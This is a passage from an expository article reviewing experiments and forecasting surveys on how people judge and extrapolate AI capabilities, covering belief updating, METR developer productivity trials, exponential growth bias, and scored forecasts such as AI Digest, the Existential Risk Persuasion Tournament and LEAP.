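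In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people became especially reluctant to use an algorithmic forecaster after watching it work, even when they saw it beat a human forecaster, according to *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). In other studies, people preferred algorithmic advice to human advice. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that both reactions could come from the same habit of lowering expectations too far after an odd failure and raising them too far after an impressive success.

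### Does a human-like appearance help?

AI products often have a name and a conversational style, which might encourage people to judge them as they would a person. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 117 participants, who made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or to an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the problems marked blue and 23% of those marked green, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best plan was to give blue problems to people and green ones to the AI.

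Half of the participants saw a named AI that appeared to type its answers. The other half saw the same performance from a "black box" with no human features. At the end, everyone chose who would do ten more problems of each colour. In the human-like version, 34% of participants assigned all the problems to the AI, compared with 15% in the black-box version. The best plan was chosen by 55% of participants in the human-like version and 73% in the black-box version.

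Some of these mistakes were worse than others. Out of 20 final problems, the best plan would yield 14.4 successes on average, giving everything to the AI 13.2, and giving everything to people 10.1. In this set-up, never using the AI would therefore lose more than three times as many successes as always using it. That ratio would be different for a task where one wrong answer does serious harm.

People don't treat AI exactly like a person, though. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 participants identical runs of successes and failures, described as coming from an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A better record raised expectations most when participants thought a human had produced it. A run of successes may therefore raise expectations of an AI system less than it would for a person, which fits the half-strength effect in the mathematics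 experiment.

People also use themselves as a guide to what an AI will do. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted a generative AI model's choices. Their predictions leaned towards what people generally choose and, separately, towards what they themselves would choose. The experiment covered choices, not abilities, but it suggests that two people who watch the same agent may expect different behaviour because they would behave differently themselves.

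### One belief for many tasks

Users of an AI agent that does several jobs could learn that it is good at some and bad at others, but they often don't. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied how people form such expectations. Each of 240 participants completed 30 trials with a simulated AI, spread across grammar, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers scripted the AI's answers, so they knew how accurate it was on each task. For every ten percentage points higher that participants estimated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they estimated it three to four points higher at the start of the next. Someone who finished the first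 task thinking the AI was right 90% of the time would therefore start the second with an estimate about nine to 12 points higher than someone who had thought 60%, before either had seen the AI attempt the new task.

Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational user would start afresh with each task, which seems too strict. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is why a single score like the ECI can summarise their performance. A strong result on the first task is therefore some evidence about the second. Users go wrong when they keep relying on that result after better evidence is available.

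Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but at only about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. For example, a user might start out thinking that an agent succeeds half the time, and hold that belief as firmly as if they had already watched ten attempts. They then see nine successes in ten new attempts. Combining the two records gives 14 successes in 20, so the user should now expect 70%. A user who adjusts at half the proper rate would expect only 60%.

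Biswas and colleagues found slow updating when they averaged responses over many trials, while Dreyfuss and Raux found strong reactions to Dewey's odd mistakes when they compared different kinds of failure. Both findings could hold if people underreact to a long, ordinary record but react sharply to one bizarre answer. If so, a funny clip could affect their opinion of an agent more than a week of routine use, but none of these experiments compared the two directly.

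### Developers who had used the tools themselves

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that first-hand experience corrected such errors only slightly. The METR trial recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. When they allowed it, developers could use any tool they liked, or none, and mostly chose the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

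Developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting a saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

The developers' predictions for individual tasks were fairly well correlated with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell which tasks would be long. But they misjudged the effect of AI. Months of use moved their estimate of it by only four points, when their initial estimate was off by 43. One likely reason is that they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. A participant in the mathematics experiment learned at once whether the AI was right, but a developer who finishes a task in 71 minutes with AI can't see that it would have taken 60 without it.

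Becker and colleagues found evidence that five factors contributed to the slowdown, including developers' over-optimism about AI and their deep knowledge of their own code. The projects were also large, averaging over a million lines of code, and the AI often lacked unwritten context about them. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The researchers warned against applying the result to small new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

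### What the follow-up changed

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, concluded that its data were an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI. The raw estimates do point towards a speed-up:

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
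|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |
| Late 2025, ten of the same developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both newer intervals include zero effect, but the bigger problem is that the data leave out some developers and tasks. METR (2026) reports that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put some off. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

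Leaving out a few such jobs can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, and one 20-hour task that AI reduces to two hours. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, but a trial that doesn't include the long task will find no effect. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, and that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before. It calls the data only very weak evidence of the size of that increase.

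The 2025 slowdown is not a reason to dismiss what developers say about today's agents, but the follow-up doesn't confirm what they say either, because it couldn't measure the tasks on which they expected the most help. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving. Developers apparently had some idea of where AI would help, even if they misjudged how much.

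METR's later fixed-task pilot avoided these gaps because nobody had to work without AI. But it compared one model with another, so it can't show how much either helps over working without AI.

### Expectations about later agents

Nobody in these experiments was asked to predict what an agent would be able to do six months later. Vafa and colleagues asked about the same model's next answer, and Biswas and colleagues kept the AI's accuracy on each task fixed. Even the experts in METR's first trial were predicting the effect of tools that already existed. The results are therefore direct evidence about Ruth's kind of mistake, expecting too much of today's product, but only indirect evidence about Daniel's.

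Dreyfuss and Raux present a theoretical model of a technology that improves over time. In the model, people who judge AI by how hard tasks are for humans adopt it later than they should, and then use it even for tasks that people do better. The same habit could thus make a person too pessimistic at first and too optimistic later. Dreyfuss and Raux derived this result from assumptions about how people learn, and have not tested it by following real users as models improve.

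The nearest evidence on expectations is a survey by METR (2026), which asked 349 technical workers between February and April how much more valuable AI made their work. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. Respondents thus remembered a gain of about 54% over the past year and expected one of 25% over the next.

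That could be a reasonable forecast of diminishing returns or too cautious. The answers about the present are also doubtful. METR examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see public work for two of them, and it was confident that both were overstating their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Most of the people METR emailed did not reply, so people with strong views about AI may also be overrepresented in the sample.

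METR wants to survey the same people again, which would let it compare their forecasts with their later reports. But if people misjudge their gains in both years, the forecasts and reports could match and both be wrong.

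## Experiments on how people extrapolate growth

The technical workers in METR's survey expected a smaller gain from AI over the next year than they remembered from the last. One possible reason is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant percentage. Psychologists and economists have studied it since the 1970s using number series, loans, savings and epidemics. The classic experiments usually assumed that growth would continue at the same rate, but nobody knows whether AI progress will.

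### Number series, loans and savings

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people five values from a growing series, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to predict a later one. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of participants gave less than half the correct value, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

The answers followed a regular pattern. If a series multiplies by e^b each year, participants behaved as if it multiplied by

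α × e^(βb)

where α was 1 or slightly more and β was usually below 0.2. The example series grows about 2.7-fold a year (*b* = 1). With α at 1 and β at 0.2, a person would multiply by only 1.2 each year.

Seeing more data points made people's predictions worse. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 Dutch students the same curves as three, five or seven points. The correct answer for the example curve was about 8,100, but their fitted results imply typical answers of about 780 with three points, 440 with five and 320 with seven. Just adding the last yearly increase (93) four times would have given 520, which is closer than the typical answers with five or seven points. Wagenaar and Timmers had expected more points to make predictions worse, because closely spaced points differ less from one another and so make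 growth look slow. For the same reason, someone who tries every new AI model might underestimate the pace more than someone who looks twice a year.

Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people make considerably smaller errors when extrapolating decreasing numbers and graphs than increasing ones. The falling cost of having AI do a fixed task may therefore be easier to project than a growing time horizon.

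The bias also appears in decisions about money. In Stango and Zinman's *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, consumers estimated the interest rate implied by a series of loan payments. When the true annual rate was 50%, the typical answer was about 30 percentage points too low. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) found that more biased households borrowed more and saved less, after controlling for many other household characteristics. This doesn't prove that the bias caused the borrowing, but it suggests that the error isn't limited to number puzzles.

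In an experiment in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow linearly over 40 years. At 7% a year, $1,000 grows to about $15,000 in that time, but someone who assumes it earns $70 in interest every year expects $3,800.

### Warnings, doubling times and logarithmic charts

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could test the bias on growth that people were following in the news. Lammers, Crusius and Gast ran three online studies with Americans in March 2020, reported in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020). In the first, participants estimated the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

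In the second study, some participants first read a short warning that US cases were doubling every three days and that many people wrongly assume steady growth. The warning partly corrected their estimates and raised support for social distancing. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* reports that educational prompts also reduced the bias in Germany.

In the third study, all participants learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, then predicted the number 15 days ahead. Those who first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart, gave final estimates 173% higher than those who predicted the final number directly. Working in steps had not helped in Wagenaar's earlier experiments, where people applied the same low multiplier at every step. It probably helped here because each step covered exactly one doubling, so participants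 knew to multiply by two.

People underestimate exponential growth less often when it is described as a doubling time than as a percentage, but most still underestimate it. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) described the same epidemic to two groups. When they described it as growing by 26% a day, 90% of participants underestimated the result, and the median answer was 15,000 cases, while the correct answer was about one million. When they described it as doubling every three days, 67% underestimated it, and the median answer was 256,000.

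Both groups did even worse when asked how many cases slower growth would prevent. This suggests that people may also misjudge the effect of faster AI progress. METR's estimated doubling time roughly halved, from seven months to 3.6 months. Over two years, a seven-month doubling time gives 11-fold growth, while a 3.6-month doubling time gives about 100-fold growth. Someone who took "twice as fast" to mean twice as much growth would expect only 22-fold growth.

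Logarithmic charts, on which each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount, can also help people predict growth. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants predicted the course of epidemics from 20 charts each. They underestimated most on ordinary charts of more advanced epidemics, while predictions from logarithmic charts came close to the correct values in some conditions. Logarithmic charts likely help because they show constant percentage growth as a straight line. Participants in Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene's *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (2022), a study of 521 people, extended linear trends precisely and with little bias.

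### Applying this to a time horizon

Suppose an agent's time horizon grows from one hour to 2.63 hours in six months, doubling every 4.3 months. A person who thinks linearly adds another 1.63 hours and expects 4.3 hours after the next six months. A person who expects constant percentage growth multiplies by 2.63 again and expects 6.9 hours.

| Months from the start | Linear growth | Exponential growth | Linear as a share of exponential |
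|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6 hours | 2.6 hours | 100% |
| 12 | 4.3 hours | 6.9 hours | 62% |
| 18 | 5.9 hours | 18.2 hours | 32% |
| 24 | 7.5 hours | 47.9 hours | 16% |

If the growth is exponential, the linear forecast for the next half-year is 38% too low. An error of that size is hard to notice when METR's upper confidence bound for a single model can be more than twice its central estimate. Extended by another year, the linear forecast is too low by a factor of six.

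The number-series experiments suggest that some people would expect even less than linear growth. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, the forecast for month 12 would be 3.2 hours.

### Why benchmark percentages mislead differently

A benchmark score can't keep doubling, because it stops at 100%. As models improve, scores typically follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A common way to compare gains at different points on the curve is to convert each score, *p*, to log-odds:

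log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 2% has log-odds of −3.89, and 4% has −3.18, so the gain is 0.71. Adding 0.71 to the log-odds roughly doubles the odds of success. At 10%, the odds are one success to nine failures, and doubling them gives about two to nine, or 18%. At 50%, the odds are even, and doubling them gives about two to one, or 67%. A score of 90% rises only to 95%.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd, a writer on AI, described a tendency to equate a rise from 2% to 4% with one from 10% to 12%, when a rise from 10% to 20% is a closer match. The log-odds calculation gives 18% instead of 20%, so doubling the score is a good shortcut when scores are low. It fails at higher scores, where it would turn 50% into 100%.

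A straight-line forecast is too low when growth is speeding up and too high when it is slowing down. If a model starts at 2% and each release adds 0.71 to its log-odds, its scores are about 2, 4, 8, 15, 26, 42, 60, 75, 86 and 93%. Someone who extends the rise from 2% to 4% in a straight line expects 6% next, but the model scores 8%. Extending the later rise from 75% to 86% the same way gives 97%, which is higher than the actual 93%.

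Forecasters can therefore underestimate AI progress overall and still expect too much on a nearly saturated benchmark. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a forecast of 88% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and an actual result of 81%.

Log-odds only approximate ability. If many of a benchmark's tasks need the same skill, a model that learns it may see its score jump from 10% to 60%. If some tasks have wrong answer keys, scores may level off well below 100%.

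Todd also had trouble deciding which trend to extend. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old pace and the new one. The faster pace continued, and Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately afterwards. But a return to the old pace was a reasonable possibility with only about a year of faster progress to go on, and expecting it was not an error of arithmetic.

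### When exponential growth stops

People can also make the opposite error and assume that exponential growth will continue for too long. The United States had about 200,000 COVID cases at the end of March 2020. If cases had kept doubling every three days, they would have exceeded 400 million in early May, more than the country's population. Schonger and Sele note that S-curves may describe such processes better in the long run.

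An S-curve is hard to distinguish from exponential growth at first. On a standard S-curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the quantity has reached. At 10% of the ceiling, the rate is only 10% lower than at the start, which would be very hard to detect in data as noisy as METR's. At half the ceiling, the rate is half its starting value. A forecaster who has seen only the early part of the curve can therefore greatly overestimate later growth.

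Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that AI was already past this halfway point. They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and put the halfway point at June 6, 2025. Their S-curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential, but they noted that the two fits are not directly comparable because METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. They presented their work as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

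A rough check suggests this S-curve was already too low. On METR's old tasks, o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 94 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) had one of 137 minutes. If the curve's halfway point fell between those two horizons, its ceiling was between 3.1 and 4.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, had an estimated horizon of 4.8 hours on the same tasks. A few months later, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours on METR's newer tasks.

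The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) overstates the case when it argues that new models from OpenAI and Anthropic effectively debunked the paper on the day it appeared, since only Anthropic's model raised the frontier. But progress continued, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that by May 2026, an early version of Mythos had an 80% horizon of just over three hours, already within the range forecast for the end of the year.

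Ge and colleagues also make a more general argument, which these results don't refute. They treat a model's ability as its basic skill multiplied by its skill at reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. When one curve flattens, a newer technique can keep the total growing roughly exponentially. That growth lasts only as long as researchers keep finding new techniques. Their fit put the turning point for reasoning in June 2026. METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time shows no sign of a slowdown, but a trend fitted over several years could hide one that began only in the summer.

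People over-extrapolate most easily from a short series. The *AGI Progress Journal* fitted a 45.5-day doubling time to six months of data, which implies 256-fold growth in a year, enough to turn a 12-hour horizon into about a year and a half of full-time work. Extending a benchmark trend to ordinary work is also risky, since Naam found much shorter horizons inside OpenAI and Google than the benchmarks imply.

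### Predicting new abilities

Extending a trend doesn't help with tasks that AI can't do at all, because a score of zero gives no rate of improvement to project. For these tasks, Erdil recommends asking how hard they are in principle, given the computing power, data and training signals available.

Erdil gives several examples of failed predictions that extended the abilities AI had at the time. In an influential 2013 paper on which jobs computers could take over, Frey and Osborne expected computers to be most useful where programmers could specify exactly what counts as success. Deep learning then produced systems that learned tasks nobody could write rules for. In the 2010s, when most successful systems classified or predicted things, some economists described AI as a cheap source of predictions. Models then began to write text and code.

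In a more recent example, Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. He started from the share of tasks that existing AI could affect, then allowed for how many would be worth automating and how much each would save. Erdil considers this estimate reasonable for better versions of existing language models, but not for AI that can do new kinds of work.

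Erdil's alternative uses the human brain as evidence of how much computing power and data are enough for human-level ability. Erdil estimates that developers already have enough of both for most tasks but lack a good enough learning algorithm. Erdil assumes that the computing power needed to find one could be anywhere from what researchers have already used to a theoretical upper limit on what evolution used, with each tenfold increase equally likely to be enough. Computing power might grow 1,000-fold by 2030, which would cover three of the roughly 15 tenfold increases in that range and give a 20% chance of finding the algorithm. Erdil halves this to 10% to account for uncertainty about the model, then argues that the final figure should be higher because developers have options that evolution lacked.

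The result depends heavily on the assumption that each tenfold step is equally likely. It is also of little use over six months, because spreading the 20% evenly gives under 2% per half-year, and it doesn't identify which ability will come next. The brain comparison is more useful as a reason not to assume that a task will stay out of reach than as a way to predict when particular advances will happen.

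People who assume that AI won't gain new skills often still expect its existing skills to improve quickly. They might expect a coding agent to become much better at coding but never learn to plan a project. A company that gives coding to agents and reserves planning for people could find this arrangement outdated within a few years. Todd made a related mistake about mathematics, expecting a larger gap than there was between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new results. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems. Past progress includes new abilities as well as better versions of old ones, so forecasts based on it should allow for both, though not every missing ability will necessarily arrive soon.

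### Experiments about AI and other algorithms

Some experiments have tested people's expectations of AI directly. In *Unaware and Unaccepting*, Nathan Meikle found that people tend to underestimate AI's capabilities because of exponential growth bias, according to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*. This supports applying the older research to AI, but doesn't show how large the error is over six months.

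Telling people that progress may be fast seems to have little effect. ScienceBlog describes an experiment in which Americans read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many fields. Even those who read that human-level AI could arrive within a few years barely revised their expectations. They may have had trouble imagining such fast change or not believed the experts.

Other experiments suggest that people underestimate how much algorithms can improve. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports that participants in 2015 research by Dietvorst and colleagues tended to think people are better than algorithms at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. In the seven studies in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people often avoided an algorithm's advice because they assumed, often wrongly, that it couldn't learn from its mistakes.

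*Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2021) found that people treated human and algorithmic advisers differently after seeing them make errors, but that this difference disappeared when the advisers showed they could learn.

These studies concerned a single algorithm learning over time, while AI agents improve mostly when developers release new models. An agent may repeat on Friday a mistake that a user corrected on Monday, because using a model does not normally retrain it. The user would be right to expect the same mistake next week, but this experience is poor evidence about a model released six months later.

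## Scored forecasts from surveys and tournaments

If people tend to underestimate accelerating growth, their forecasts of AI progress should be too low. Since 2022, several organisations have collected forecasts with fixed dates, and enough of those dates have passed to test this. Many of the forecasts were too low, but some were accurate and a few were too high.

### AI Digest's survey for 2025

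AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, collected the answers between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, so the forecasts covered about a year. It recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, about three-quarters of respondents had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

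| Measure | Start of the survey | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
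| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code a model starts with and 1 matches human experts. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was 6.6 points too low on average. Without Cybench, the average error is two points.

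These forecasts were much more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. A forecast that scores would stay where they were after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 would have missed by 47 points on Cybench, 48 on OSWorld and 17 on FrontierMath. The median forecasts missed by 20, 13 and one, respectively. The advantage was small only on SWE-bench Verified, where the median forecast missed by seven points and a no-change forecast would have missed by nine.

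The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was close to the actual result because it combined early forecasts that were too low with later ones that were too high. o3 was announced partway through the survey and raised the best score from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that this was already higher than earlier participants' median forecast for the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's review, forecasts made before the announcement were about 30 points too low, and those made after it were about 10 points too high. A different mix of early and late answers would have moved the overall median away from the result.

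The later group seems to have read too much into one striking release. The Epoch analyst who wrote the review made the same mistake, expecting in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50% by December. The 24% starting point, which OpenAI had measured itself, was also too high. Epoch's own tests, which decided the final result, gave o3 at most 18.7%.

On Cybench, some participants argued that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because these would suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks. On SWE-bench Verified, participants had good reasons to expect higher scores than the models achieved. Developers were competing hard on that benchmark, and its scores had reached the steep part of the S-curve. Together, models had solved 87% of the problems at least once, but no single model reached that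 score.

The results are less exact than they look in the table. The RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI didn't have scores for two strong models that might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. Epoch AI first recorded an OSWorld result of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, just above the human baseline of 72.4%. Agents may therefore have reached that baseline a few months before April 2026, the date used earlier to calculate the lag after Operator's launch.

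### Revenue, risk and public concern

The same people did worse on questions about AI's effects. Annualised revenue (roughly a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) came to almost twice the median forecast. Part of the error came from the outdated starting figure AI Digest had given participants, a total of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic together were already at about $6.4 billion.

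The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the outdated figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly $6 billion of the $14 billion error. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, whereas many participants had expected a trend of two- or threefold growth to continue.

Later revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters, who have top records in forecasting tournaments mostly about geopolitics, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. Todd reports that the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, which Lifland and Kokotajlo found too fast on most quantitative measures, underestimated revenue. It forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

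By contrast, participants overestimated the rise in public concern. The median forecast was about 1.6 percentage points, and the actual rise was about 0.2. Some expected more than 5% of Americans to name technology as the main problem, because they thought job losses and worries about safety would attract much more attention. People who follow AI closely may overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it.

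AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median participant gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Here the result is

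(0.40² + 0.70² + 0.35²) / 3 = 0.26

Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. Three questions are too few to say much about skill. On biology, many participants argued that models wouldn't help experts invent new kinds of threat, which was probably right. But meaningful help to people with only basic training was enough for a higher rating, and participants were wrong not to expect it.

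### How wide the ranges were

AI Digest let participants add a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result, because a median forecast can be close to the result even when most people are far too sure of their own answers. Across the seven questions in the table, an average of 77% of the ranges contained the result, close to the 80% expected with good calibration.

The results for single questions vary much more, because all participants are forecasting the same outcome. If they had all given the same range, the share containing the result would have been either 0% or 100%. The 87% for RE-Bench therefore mainly reflects a result close to what most people expected, and the 58% for revenue reflects a result that was not. Fewer than 150 people gave a usable range on each question, and they may have thought harder about uncertainty than those who didn't give one.

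Nicholas Carlini (2025), a computer scientist who studies AI security, found much worse calibration among readers of a personal website. In late 2024, Carlini asked them 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and they answered with ranges they were 90% sure would contain the correct answer. For one question, they estimated what percentage of participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Their ranges were so narrow and far apart that at most half can contain the correct answer, whatever it turns out to be.

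This kind of overconfidence can be seen before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose three people forecast the same result, and each is 90% sure of a different range: 10–30%, 40–60% and 70–90%. The ranges don't overlap, so at least two of the three people will be wrong. They could have given wider ranges, since even 0–100% was allowed.

Carlini saw the same pattern across all the questions, both among people who expected AI to transform the economy and those who expected it to fade. Some readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. On the programming question, some put the top of their range below 50%, although existing models could probably already beat half the participants in some contests. Carlini suggested that these readers may have last tried AI in early 2023, when it was much worse at programming.

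Carlini measured only the width of the ranges because it was too early to grade the answers. The 2027 questions are still open. The longer horizon may partly explain the contrast with AI Digest's participants. AI Digest also gave people the current value of each measure, which would have stopped them from forecasting a level that AI had already passed.

Forecasts that are well calibrated on average can also be consistently wrong on one subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about one million questions from four forecasting platforms, in which events happened about as often as forecast. The researchers still found consistent overestimates or underestimates in some important areas. A person's record on elections or wars may therefore be a poor guide to their accuracy on AI.

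### The 2022 tournament

The clearest test of this is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts between June and October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes by mid-2025.

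On AI, both groups had expected much less than what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to four outcomes:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
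| The score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

How strongly this counts against the superforecasters depends on how closely the four outcomes are linked. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be the product of their probabilities, or about one in 32,000. But faster progress in language models would make all four more likely. If they were linked as closely as possible, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, 2.3%, or about one in 43. The actual link is somewhere between these extremes, so the table is good evidence that superforecasters expected too little progress, but much weaker evidence than four independent misses would be.

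The experts' advantage on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about technology. On green technology, that optimism made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. The experts' forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high.

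Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of the educated public. But the typical individual in either group didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule would forecast AI benchmarks very poorly, as the AI Digest results show.

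The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, though even the median didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation. The median of many forecasts is therefore probably a better guide to what AI will do in six months than one impressive forecaster. But a median can't correct an error that most forecasters share, and most of them shared one about AI in 2022.

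### LEAP and the first results for 2026

The institute now runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, who answered in August and September 2025. The experts include 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, so fewer than half are computer scientists or people working in industry.

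Several of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 proved too low long before that date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts, collected from November 20 to December 20, 2025, of how well AI would do on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

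The forecast for 2030 was reached almost immediately, but the error is smaller than that suggests because the test contained only 15 problems. The median expert had in effect predicted two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five. A reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two to the total solved by AI. Even so, the experts clearly underestimated the pace of progress. Todd gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems out of 15.

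LEAP and AI Digest both collected forecasts of the best score on FrontierMath. Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and predicted 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI Digest's participants had predicted 40% for the end of 2025, and were right. The best score then rose to 94% by September 2026. AI Digest had attracted people who expected rapid progress, and on this question they did much better than LEAP's broader panel, even though the panel had more recent information.

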